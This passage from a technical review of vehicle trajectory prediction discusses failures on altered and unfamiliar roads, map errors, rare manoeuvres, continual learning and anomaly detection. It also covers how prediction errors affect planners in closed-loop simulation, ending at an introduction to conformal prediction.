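The 66% is the share of scenes in which at least one bend caused a failure, but a car entering a new city would not meet the worst possible bend at every corner. With the mildest changes, LaneGCN left the road in only 8% of scenes. The speed limit also allows fast cornering. At 10 m/s on the rippling road, the sideways acceleration is 0.7 g, and most drivers would have slowed well before the bend. Some failures may therefore come from combining sharp bends with speeds that drivers rarely choose there.

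The researchers also searched street maps of four places, including Paris and Hong Kong, for roads that resembled the altered ones, and LaneGCN predicted paths that left the road at some of them. These examples show that the failure also occurs on real roads, but not how often.

Newer networks can fail in the same way. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same changes to 100 Argoverse 2 scenes. Predictions from HPTR, a more recent transformer, left the road in 66% of cases, the same share as LaneGCN's in the original test.

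Three remedies have reduced the failures by very different amounts. Bahari and colleagues retrained LaneGCN on a mixture of original and altered scenes, which cut its rate from 66% to 46% without changing its accuracy on ordinary roads. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added a training penalty for leaving the road:

L = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ max( d(ŷₖ(t)) + m, 0 )

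Here d is the distance to the edge of the drivable area, negative inside it, and m is a safety margin. The penalty applies to all K paths, unlike the winner-takes-all loss. Together with two other penalties, it reduced off-road errors by 37% on average in altered scenes, with little change in accuracy on ordinary scenes.

Abouelazm and colleagues instead built the road into the output. Their network places each point of a path between the left boundary L and the right boundary R of a permitted route:

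point = w L + (1 − w) R, with w between 0 and 1

The network also predicts accelerations, and a simple steering model turns the two into a path that a car could drive. This cut HPTR's off-road rate from 66% to 1%, but the test partly guarantees that result because it uses the same altered map to limit the paths and to check whether they leave the road. On ordinary scenes, minFDE rose from 1.71 to 1.82 metres and the miss rate from 26% to 30%. Drivers also pull onto verges and into unmapped driveways, which a network confined to permitted routes cannot forecast.

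Small deliberate changes in a neighbouring vehicle's motion can also raise prediction errors greatly.

### Wrong and missing maps

All three remedies rely on a correct map, but the maps in public datasets contain errors. Bahari and colleagues traced more than 90% of the off-road forecasts in unaltered scenes to mistakes in the mapped drivable area rather than in the forecasts. Abouelazm and colleagues could not extract boundaries in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenes, because lanes were missing or the drivable area had gaps.

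Those maps describe the road on the day of recording, so an old map in a car can be wrong about a whole stretch of road, most obviously at roadworks. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded a motorway where one carriageway was closed and all traffic used the other. They drove the same 6–7 kilometres by day and by night about a week apart, and the layout changed slightly in between. Temporary markings also vary by region, in colour and shape. Their tests cover object detection and the ego vehicle's own path, but don't measure how such changes affect forecasts for other vehicles. A predictor using a map made before the closure would forecast that other vehicles follow lanes that are now closed.

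A car can avoid relying on old maps by building one from its cameras and lidar as it drives, but this map extends only as far as the sensors can see. A target travelling at 15 m/s covers 90 metres in a 6-second forecast, which may take it beyond the edge of the map. A lorry that hides a van may also hide the slip road that the van is about to take, so the vehicle and the lane are missing at the same time, whereas experiments usually remove one at a time. With a stored map, if the car misjudges its own heading by 1 degree, a lane 60 metres ahead is about 1 metre out of place, which could put a target near the lane marking in the wrong lane.

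Prediction without a map is possible but less accurate in cities, as the VectorNet tests showed. *CAMNet* (2025) uses no map and forecasts from the positions that vehicles broadcast to each other by radio. In its tests, networks trained on Argoverse 2 and run on such broadcasts without retraining all did worse than a constant-velocity model.

### Rare manoeuvres

A network can also fail in a familiar city when a driver does something unusual. Feng and colleagues split MTR's nuScenes results by manoeuvre. The table gives brier-minFDE for a version trained on nuScenes alone and one trained on all three datasets.

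| Manoeuvre | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight on | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| U-turn to the right | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| All vehicles | 2.86 | 2.27 |

More training data improved predictions for turning vehicles much more than for vehicles going straight. The U-turn scores are uncertain because the datasets contain very few U-turns. Feng and colleagues write that the combined training set improved predictions for every type of movement, but predictions for stationary vehicles got slightly worse.

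The gain also almost disappeared for the hardest targets, those that a Kalman filter missed by 50 to 100 metres. The score for these was 4.25 after training on nuScenes alone and 4.20 after training on all the datasets. Even when MTR was trained on Waymo's 1.8 million examples and tested on Waymo's own data, it scored 5.96 for U-turns to the right, against an average of 2.12.

Forecasts are even worse for manoeuvres absent from training. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, left U-turns appear in Argoverse 2's validation data but not in its training data. HPTR's minFDE for them was 20.19 metres, nearly twelve times its average. Their boundary-based version reduced this to 3.84 metres, because one of the permitted routes led back in the opposite direction. But all of its forecasts ended more than 2 metres from the vehicle's true final position, so by the usual measure it missed every U-turn.

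Errors also tend to be larger when a collision is closer in time. Chen and colleagues grouped the Taiwanese scenes by the shortest time to collision between the target and a different kind of road user. Errors were largest in scenes with less than 2 seconds and smallest in scenes with more than 4 seconds. Scooters and motorcycles were generally the hardest to predict.

### More varied training data

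Combining datasets gave Feng and colleagues their best results, but the benefit depended on the network. MTR, with 60 million parameters, improved from 2.86 to 2.27 on nuScenes and from 2.08 to 1.99 on Argoverse 2. AutoBot, with 1.5 million, improved on nuScenes but got slightly worse on Argoverse 2 (from 2.51 to 2.54). One pass through the combined data took MTR about an hour on eight graphics processors and AutoBot 5 minutes.

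The combined training set included data from every dataset in the test, so the experiment shows that variety helps in places already covered, but not how well the network would do in a new one. Testing on a dataset left out of training is better. Bouzidi and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on nuPlan. But Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* that nuPlan shares city maps with nuScenes, which was one of the four. They trained only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh recordings and tested on nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore.

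Simulated traffic is cheaper to collect but has helped less. Feng and colleagues generated 30,000 artificial scenes and trained AutoBot on them. On nuScenes, the model scored 14.35 (lower is better) after training on the artificial scenes alone, 3.55 after training on nuScenes alone, and 3.56 after training on both.

### Simpler descriptions of a path

A network that outputs 60 unconstrained positions can learn the errors in its training labels. Abouelazm and colleagues checked Argoverse 2's recorded paths against limits on acceleration and curvature, and found that about 29% contained at least one step that a car could not perform, compared with 89% of HPTR's predicted paths. Jitter in recorded paths depends on one company's sensors and software, so what a network learns by reproducing it does not carry over to other data.

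Fewer degrees of freedom leave less room for this. One option is to describe a path by the distance travelled along a lane and the sideways offset from its centre. In these coordinates, a car that follows a bend at steady speed moves in a straight line, so an unfamiliar bend looks like a familiar one. PRIME, the planner-based predictor, uses such coordinates. Abouelazm and colleagues object that each lane needs its own coordinates and its own pass through the network, and that lane changes are awkward to express.

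Zong and colleagues rely on the physics of a car, which is the same in every city. Like the hybrid models described earlier, their network predicts changes in heading and speed, and a vehicle model converts these into a path. They also divide the encoded map into two halves. During training, they replace one half with random noise and penalise any change in the forecast, so the network learns to store the information its forecast depends on in the other half. They hope that the protected half will hold general features, such as how lanes connect, and the noisy half local details, such as lane width. Their method beat the alternatives in transfers from nuPlan to nuScenes and from Waymo's data to nuPlan. The division may still fail in an unseen city, because the network has no information about which features will matter there.

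### Learning new places without losing old ones

A company that enters a new city can continue training its existing network on recordings from there. The main drawback of this *continual learning* is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what the network learned earlier. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo examples and then on Argoverse 2. Its score improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 and worsened by 0.52 on Waymo. When they reversed the order, its score improved by 2.06 on Waymo and worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2.

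Forgetting seems to be worse when the two datasets differ more. Westny and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the datasets' divergence and the loss on the original data. With only 20 pairs of datasets, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.91.

An average can also hide which scenes a network has forgotten. In *Toward zero-forget continual learning for interactive trajectory prediction*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *case-level forgetting* for a network getting worse at individual scenes it used to predict well. Their system adds a new part, or expert, when the new data differ enough from the old, and leaves the earlier experts unchanged. It forgot nothing when the researchers specified which expert each scene belonged to.

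On the road, the system doesn't have that information, so it has to choose an expert itself, and a wrong choice has the same effect as forgetting. The network also grows with each expert. Keeping the old recordings and retraining on everything avoids both problems, but takes more computing and storage each time.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

To choose an expert, Li and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on one kind of scene, it rebuilds similar scenes well and others badly, so the difference between the input X and the rebuilt version X̂ measures unfamiliarity:

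score = ‖X − X̂‖²

The same score could make a car drive more cautiously, or switch to a simpler predictor, when a scene is unfamiliar to every expert. This would help because distribution shift also undermines statistical guarantees calibrated on familiar traffic.

Switching from a network to a simpler predictor in unfamiliar scenes helps only if the simpler predictor is better there. In *CAMNet*, a constant-velocity rule was better than the network on the radio broadcasts. Zong and colleagues criticise an earlier system that switches between a learned predictor and a constant-velocity rule, because in an unfamiliar turn the network may be wrong and the rule predicts that the vehicle will go straight. The lane-following model in Bahari and colleagues' test would predict the turn if the map was right.

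Detectors of unfamiliar scenes also raise false alarms. Suppose one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes but also 5% of ordinary ones. Of every 10,000 scenes, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so about five alarms in six are false. Each false alarm replaces a good forecast with a cruder one or slows the car for no reason. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scenes.

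Some dangerous scenes will not raise the anomaly score. If the sensors miss a lorry in front of a van, the input shows a van on an open lane, which is one of the most common scenes in motorway datasets. An autoencoder would rebuild that scene almost perfectly, so the score would stay low.

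## Simulation with a planner: when prediction errors become driving errors

A forecast error can lead the ego vehicle to brake too late, brake unnecessarily or drive on safely, depending on the planner that receives the forecast.

### How a planner uses a forecast

A planner usually compares candidate paths by their cost. Progress along the route lowers the cost, and harsh steering or braking raises it. Forecasts add a term that grows as a candidate path comes close to another vehicle's predicted position. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, draw an ellipse around each predicted position and compute η, the ego vehicle's distance from that position, scaled to equal 1 on the edge of the ellipse. The term is roughly

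cost = w Σᵢ pᵢ Σₜ max(1 − ηᵢ(t), 0)

where pᵢ is the probability of vehicle i's forecast path and w sets how much the term counts. The published version smooths the maximum and adds a smaller, more heavily weighted ellipse inside the first.

A planner may accept a near miss to make more progress, because other terms can outweigh the cost of the near miss. A *constraint* prevents this. Hu and colleagues discard any candidate path that brings the ego vehicle's outline within 5 centimetres of another vehicle's predicted outline. Without this check, collisions on 36 simulated routes rose from 10 to 17. Removing the reward for progress cut them to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. A car that hardly moves seldom crashes, so collision counts are hard to interpret without a measure of progress.

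The planner also needs a rule for vehicles with several predicted paths. Hu and colleagues use only the most probable one. When they required clearance from every path with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

A *contingency planner* prepares for several possible paths of another vehicle without having to avoid them all at once. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 17.9 m/s, and a van in the next lane is 25 metres ahead at 10 m/s. The forecast gives an 80% chance that the van stays in its lane and a 20% chance that it pulls out, and it will be clear in one second which it is doing. A planner that uses only the most probable path keeps the ego vehicle at the same speed. If the van then pulls out, the gap has shrunk to 17 metres, and the ego vehicle must brake at 4.4 m/s² to match the van's speed while staying 10 metres behind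 it.

A contingency planner computes one plan for each path the van might take and requires the plans to be identical for the first second. During that second, the ego vehicle might brake at 1.5 m/s². If the van stays in its lane, the ego vehicle has lost 1.5 m/s and can soon regain it. If the van pulls out, braking at 2.6 m/s² after that is enough. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar idea to junctions with a blocked view, where the planner computes an efficient path and a cautious fallback.

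Many planners treat forecasts as fixed, although other drivers respond to what the self-driving car does. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* calls for forecasts that depend on the self-driving car's plan, so that a planner can compare how a driver in the next lane would respond to each option.

### Braking too late and braking for nothing

At 17.9 m/s (40 mph), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 3 seconds and covers

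v² / 2a = 17.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 27 metres

Suppose a car comes out of a side road and stops across the lane, and the ego vehicle has just enough room to stop. For half a second, the forecast shows the other car clearing the lane, so the planner does not brake. The ego vehicle covers another 9 metres at full speed. Its speed at the point where it should have stopped is

√(2 × a × v × delay) = √(2 × 6 × 17.9 × 0.5) ≈ 10 m/s

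or 23 mph. A delay of one sixth of the braking time leaves more than half the speed, because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while it is still going fast. The forecast itself may have been wrong by only 4 or 5 metres, the difference between a car that blocks the lane and one that has just cleared it. A wrong forecast of another car's movement also preceded the 2025 crash of a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas, which a later section covers.

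The opposite mistake can be dangerous too. Suppose the forecast wrongly shows a car in the next lane cutting in. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for 1 second, until a new forecast shows the car staying in its lane, and then continues at 11.9 m/s. A driver following at the same original speed reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard to match the ego vehicle's new speed. The gap between them shrinks by 9 metres: 3 in the first second, 3 in the next half second and 3 while the follower slows down. If the follower started 10 metres behind, 1 metre is left.

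The effect of a prediction error depends as much on where the other vehicle is as on the size of the error. Suppose the ego vehicle plans to stop 2 metres behind the point where it predicts the car ahead will stop. If that car stops 5 metres short of the prediction, the ego vehicle hits it at 6 m/s. A 5-metre error in the forecast for the car behind usually leaves the plan to stop unchanged, because the driver behind controls that gap. Average displacement error counts both errors equally. An error about a car behind becomes dangerous when the ego vehicle is about to change lanes in front of it.

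*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) measures both missed and unnecessary braking. It compares several perception systems that feed the same braking controller on 155 simulated routes, each driven three times. A collision counts as preventable only if the need to brake arose at least v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is speed in m/s (3.4 seconds at 17.9 m/s), and the impact was not from the side or rear. Each system had between 2 and 8 preventable collisions in 465 runs, too few to rank the systems reliably. The systems differed more clearly in unnecessary hard braking, and the one with the least also missed the fewest occasions when braking was required.

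### Accuracy on recordings and driving in a simulator

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of predictors inside a driving loop. They chose ten, from constant velocity to LaneGCN and transformers, and trained the learned ones on traffic from the simulator they later used for testing. Two predictors were too slow to drive with, which left eight.

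The team paired each predictor with two planners. RVO uses a single forecast at each step and picks a velocity that avoids collisions. DESPOT searches many possible futures, accounting for uncertainty and other road users' responses. Both planners controlled only the car's speed along a fixed 50-metre route, and the team tested each predictor in 50 scenes. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. The car rarely collided under DESPOT, so the team measured safety by how often it came within 1 metre of another road user.

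A predictor's average displacement error on recorded data had no significant correlation with its driving score under either planner, RVO or DESPOT. With DESPOT, less accurate predictors tended to produce better driving. But the error that Tran and colleagues measured during the simulated drives correlated strongly with driving performance. In the simulator, unlike in a recording, each predictor changes how the ego vehicle behaves, other road users respond, and the predictor then has to forecast those responses. Tran and colleagues call this difference the *dynamics gap* and estimate that it accounts for 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance with RVO and 70% with DESPOT.

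Eight predictors are few data points for a correlation. The strong correlation also compares two measurements from the same drives, so prediction error and driving performance may affect each other. A car that drives smoothly probably makes the traffic around it easier to predict. The better error measure requires a simulator, so using it does not avoid the need for simulation.

Computing time had a clearer effect. Tran and colleagues ran the simulator at normal speed, ten times slower and thirty times slower, which gave DESPOT more time to plan each step. The table shows the driving scores (higher is better).

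| Predictor | Time per forecast | Normal speed | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest recorded neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

DESPOT needs forecasts for many possible futures at every step. With 33 milliseconds per step, it has time for about 33 constant-velocity forecasts in a row but only one from LaneGCN. When the simulation runs at a thirtieth of normal speed, DESPOT has time for about 40 from LaneGCN. At that speed, the LSTM performed better than constant velocity, but LaneGCN still did not. RVO needs only one forecast per step, so the extra time made no difference. Slow prediction is therefore most harmful with the planners that could make the best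 use of the predictor.

### Large and small networks with two planners

The comparison by Bouzidi and colleagues is the most useful one for current networks. They tested MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, and a reduced version of each with 50% to 86% fewer parameters. They used a kinematic predictor as the lower reference point and an *oracle*, which supplies the other vehicles' true future paths, as the upper one.

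The simulated drives came from nuPlan, whose recordings the networks had not seen in training. To find scenes in which forecasts matter, the team looked for pairs of paths that cross or merge and compared the arrival times of the two road users:

difference = | d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂ |

Here d is the distance to the crossing point and v the speed. If the ego vehicle is 2 seconds from the point and a van is 4 seconds from it, the difference is 2 seconds. The team kept 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which this difference fell to 3 seconds or less. The other road users followed their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle did.

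One planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable path of each vehicle. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, whose plan has a branch for each set of predicted paths that requires a different response. nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, time to collision and comfort. It drops to 0 for any scene in which the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The table gives minFDE in metres, first on nuPlan recordings and then during the simulated drives.

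| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | minFDE, recordings | minFDE, simulation | Single-path planner: collisions | Score | Contingency planner: collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 1.43 | 2.20 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR, reduced | 9.3 | 1.43 | 2.31 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
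| Wayformer, reduced | 3.9 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.47 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot, reduced | 0.74 | 2.49 | 2.59 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic, one path / six paths | – | 7.85 / 4.32 | 8.22 / 4.00 | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

Changing the planner mattered more than changing the network. With every predictor, the contingency planner had fewer collisions and a higher score. Across the six learned predictors, collisions fell from 40 to 16 in 300 drives. Part of the drop came from more cautious driving, since average speeds fell by 0.5 to 1.5 m/s.

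Even with the oracle's perfect forecasts, the single-path planner crashed in 6 of the 50 scenes, as often as with MTR. The contingency planner crashed once with the oracle. The oracle's score with this planner was 0.881, which was 0.03 above the best learned predictor's, so better forecasts could have added little in these scenes.

The ranking of the learned predictors is much less certain. Bouzidi and colleagues highlight that the reduced MTR drove better than the full one, with collision rates of 2% and 8% under the contingency planner (one crash against four). Even if the full model crashed in three scenes where the reduced one did not, and never the reverse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven one time in four. The experiment supports the claim that the full model brought no large benefit, but it is too small to show that the reduced one is safer.

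The kinematic predictor's results show how much driving scores depend on the planner. Its errors were several times larger than those of the networks, yet with the single-path planner it scored the same as MTR. It crashed more often than MTR, so it must have done better in the remaining scenes, and one likely reason is that its forecasts were steadier. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far a predicted endpoint moved from one update to the next, divided by the vehicle's speed. The result was about 1 for the kinematic predictor, 2.6 for MTR and 5.5 for AutoBot. When two paths are almost equally probable, a small change in the input can change which one ranks first, which may explain AutoBot's low scores with the single-path planner.

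Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between such consistency and driving performance. The results may differ because the RVO planner keeps no plan from one step to the next, so a changed forecast cannot disrupt an earlier plan. The later result also rests largely on the two versions of AutoBot, whose forecasts were the least consistent.

With the contingency planner, driving stayed about as good until the average prediction error in simulation passed roughly 1.3 metres. This supports a threshold below which a few centimetres' improvement on a leaderboard makes almost no difference to driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary evidence from a team at Waymo. When the team enlarged one type of network and its training data, failures in simulation fell steadily as the open-loop loss fell. This relationship did not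 hold across different types of network. Open-loop loss can therefore give a developer some guidance when scaling one design, but much less when choosing between designs.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Developers would like a score that reflects driving without the cost of running a simulator. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) proposed weighting each vehicle's forecast error by how strongly the ego vehicle's plan depends on that forecast, and Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone extended the idea to detection errors in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021). From recordings of human driving, the method learns a planning cost C, a weighted sum of features such as closeness to other vehicles. The sensitivity to vehicle n is the size of the gradient

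| ∂C / ∂ŷₙ |

which is how much the cost changes when vehicle n's predicted position ŷₙ shifts slightly.

Suppose a planner is nine times as sensitive to prediction errors for the car ahead as for the car behind. One predictor is wrong by 5 metres about the car ahead and 1 metre about the car behind, and another has the same errors the other way round. Both have an average error of 3 metres. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first has a weighted average error of 4.6 metres and the second 1.4 metres.

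The method is limited because a gradient describes only the effect of small shifts. If a forecast wrongly places a van two lanes away, moving it by a few centimetres hardly changes the cost, so the error would get almost no weight even though it hides the danger. Tran and colleagues also object that such scores still use fixed recordings and so leave out the dynamics gap. In their test, counting only the road users that might affect the plan improved the correlation between accuracy and driving performance by about 0.2. Measuring errors inside the simulator improved it by 0.77 with the RVO planner and 1.16 with DESPOT.

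The scenario-based score from Da and colleagues, introduced earlier, replaces weights for individual vehicles with one weight for the whole scene:

score = P × spread − (1 − P) × ADE

P is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. Across the simulated scenes, the score's correlation with driving performance was between 0.18 and 0.27, depending on the predictor. For negative ADE, where higher also means better, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.40.

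Taken literally, the second result means that the car drove better in scenes where the forecasts were worse. Speed is a likely reason, because vehicles on an open road move fast, which makes errors in metres large and also earns the ego vehicle a high mark for efficiency. If so, the correlation across scenes mostly compares fast scenes with slow ones and does not show which predictor to install. The new score's correlation with driving performance has the right sign, but at 0.27 it explains only 7% of the variation. The score also subtracts a length in metres from an area in square metres, so the relative weight of the two terms depends on the unit of length.

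### Scores for the ego vehicle's own plan

Two studies from 2026 compare open-loop and closed-loop results on a larger scale, but they score the path planned for the ego vehicle, not forecasts for other vehicles. Wang and colleagues collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM, which checks a 4-second plan against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, which drives the system through simulated routes. For seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, which could easily be due to chance.

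NAVSIM's own score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. It checks the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from a recorded path:

score = (no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision check. Nearly all the systems passed that check in over 98% of cases, so their scores on it differed little. A very cautious system ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes driving too slowly. The exact ranking of these measures could change, because the comparison included only eight systems, which also differed in sensors and training data.

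Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (median distance 1.2 metres) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres). Slower traffic in the collision scenes could explain part of this difference. In a more convincing experiment, they kept the endpoint of each plan and smoothed the points before it. This changed the average displacement by 3 centimetres but raised one system's driving score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. The original points implied accelerations and turns that the car could not follow.

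These results apply only partly to forecasts. A jagged plan harms the ego vehicle directly because its controller has to follow it, whereas a jagged forecast for a van matters only if it changes the ego vehicle's plan. In both cases, distance from a recorded path does not measure the properties that the next module depends on.

### Neighbours that replay a recording or follow a model

In most driving simulations, the surrounding vehicles replay a recording or follow a simple driver model. Bouzidi and colleagues chose replay so that they could compare every predictor in identical traffic. But replayed vehicles cannot react to the ego vehicle. If it enters a junction a second later than the recorded car did, a driver who would have slowed for it keeps going. This may have caused some of the oracle's six crashes with the single-path planner. Replay also makes the oracle possible, because the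 other vehicles' future paths are fixed in advance, whereas on a real road they depend on what the ego vehicle does.

Neither method estimates how often a human driver would run into the back of a car that brakes needlessly. In the earlier example, a replayed follower 10 metres behind would hit the ego vehicle after about 2 seconds, although a real driver would probably brake. Benchmarks such as nuPlan therefore leave out collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. A follower controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model has no reaction delay, so it brakes at once and avoids the collision.

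When the planner leaves the recorded route, the ego vehicle can enter areas that the recording car's sensors never covered. *Shift & Drift* (2026) points out that the simulator then shows empty road where a car may have been. Recordings from above avoid this problem, but they usually lack the map formats and software that planners need.

*DriveE2E* (2025) tested the effect of such missing vehicles. Its simulated junctions are based on data from roadside sensors, which record all the traffic. The researchers removed every vehicle that the ego vehicle's cameras had not seen and ran the driving systems again. Two systems' scores rose slightly, from 62.3 to 64.2 and from 29.0 to 29.9, while a third fell from 48.5 to 46.7. The paper concludes that missing vehicles make the test easier. This is plausible but weakly supported, because all three changes are smaller than the variation of about 5 points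 that Wang and colleagues report between repeated runs on a similar benchmark.

Neighbours controlled by a learned model are more realistic in principle, but unseen vehicles cause problems for these models too. In *AutoWorld* (2026), a traffic simulator that used only tracks and a map had a collision rate of 58% in nuPlan's most occluded scenes. Adding lidar data reduced the rate to 43%, and the paper's own model, which also learns from unlabelled sensor data, reduced it to 15%. If simulated cars collide with each other that often, a crash involving the ego vehicle may be weak evidence about its predictor.

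### Missing observations in a driving loop

Several experiments connect missing observations with driving, though none covers every step from a gap in a track to a crash. Tran and colleagues came close. They measured the correlation between prediction accuracy and driving performance twice, once counting only road users with complete observations and once also counting those with gaps. Including road users with gaps improved the correlation by 0.16 with the DESPOT planner and worsened it by 0.22 with RVO, which relies mainly on the near-term part of a forecast. The test shows how gaps affect the usefulness of an accuracy score, but not how many extra near misses they caused.

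Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, followed one failure through a complete system, the open-source driving software Autoware. In the original simulated scene, the ego vehicle travelled 60 metres and changed lanes in 30 seconds. The team then added four cars in the neighbouring lane. With more objects to detect, the share of lidar frames that took longer than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the system dropped those late frames. The failure then developed in steps:

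1. After more than a second without a detection, the tracker deleted a car's track.
2. When the car reappeared, the tracker gave it a new track with no history.
3. The forecast made from this empty history was poor and soon disagreed with the car's detected position.
4. The disagreement triggered replanning again and again, and the ego vehicle stopped indefinitely although the lane change was safe.

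Experiments on recorded data rarely imitate this broken-track failure. When Pham and colleagues dropped frames from nuScenes recordings instead, the average displacement between the old and new forecasts was at most 0.24 metres, partly because no more than two frames in a row were missing. The effect was therefore mild in an open-loop test, even though the simulation had produced a complete stop. But the simulation is a single demonstration, and the added cars changed the traffic as well as the computing load. A run with the same cars and no dropped frames would have separated the effect of the traffic from that of the dropped frames.

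The largest experiment, *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into Waymo recordings so that each emerged from behind an obstruction at a chosen moment before a possible collision. The researchers created these hazards because replaying 33,648 recordings produced only three suitable conflicts. Each planner drove every scene twice, once with the hidden road users missing entirely from its input and once with the obstructions made transparent.

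For each scene, the team also searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would avoid the collision. The table covers 31 scenes with a hidden vehicle. In these scenes, no manoeuvre avoided the collision once the vehicle had appeared, but at least one did if the planner received the vehicle's position earlier. The last column gives the median distance that each planner covered in 4 seconds with no hazard present.

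| Planner | Collisions, vehicle hidden | Collisions, vehicle visible | Distance without hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 100% | 4% | 63 m |
| Same model, driving slower | 11% | 2% | 37 m |
| Same model, imagining hidden vehicles | 16% | 4% | 49 m |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates and ranks candidate paths | 69% | 45% | 61 m |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 90% | 90% | 64 m |

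For most of these planners, the missing observation caused many of the collisions. The model that allows for hidden vehicles prevented most of them and kept about three quarters of its speed. Making the obstructions transparent did not help LatentDriver, probably because its input covers only an area of 80 by 20 metres, which can leave out a vehicle in plain view. The collision rates are far higher than in ordinary traffic because the scenes were chosen so that a collision is unavoidable once the vehicle appears.

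Seeing a hazard earlier did not always reduce collisions. When Ma and colleagues increased the time between a cyclist's appearance and the possible collision from 1 to 3 seconds, PDM-Closed's collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but LatentDriver's rose, apparently because it often passed the danger point before a late-appearing cyclist arrived. In a separate check, 35 of 56 collisions that disappeared when the obstructions were transparent could also have been avoided with the obstructions in place, if the planner had responded better after the hazard appeared.

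*BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) describes a system that deletes a car once another vehicle hides it, then plans a path through the place where the car is about to be. A system that kept an estimate of the hidden car planned a path that left more room around it. The example suggests how a planner could handle a car that has just disappeared from view, but it is open-loop, so no simulated car drove either plan.

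Bouzidi and colleagues' framework could supply the missing experiment. Researchers would delete parts of the tracks in the ways described earlier, rerun the same scenes, and record the forecast errors alongside the collisions. Fifty scenes would be too few. If gaps raised the collision rate from 5% to 8%, detecting the change reliably would take roughly

16 × 0.065 × 0.935 / 0.03² ≈ 1,080

independent scenes with complete tracks and as many with damaged ones, where 0.065 is the average of the two rates and 0.03 the difference. Running each scene both ways would reduce the number, because the two runs would share the same traffic.

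## Mathematical guarantees and what they assume

Researchers can count collisions only in the scenes they simulate, but a mathematical guarantee covers every scene that meets its assumptions, including scenes nobody has recorded. Its value on the road therefore depends on how often those assumptions hold.

Engineers have three main ways to limit the harm from a wrong forecast. *Conformal prediction* uses a predictor's past errors to draw a region around each new forecast that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. *Reachable sets* cover every position a vehicle could reach, whatever the forecast. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* sets the minimum gap that lets a car stop in time when the one ahead brakes hard.

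### Conformal prediction

Suppose a team has 99 recorded cases that its predictor never trained on. For each one, the team measures how far the forecast was from the truth 3 seconds ahead. It sorts these *calibration errors* and takes the p-th smallest as its radius, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

K is the number of cases, δ is the failure rate the team accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With K = 99 and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4.2 metres, the team draws a circle with a radius of 4.2 metres around every new forecast.

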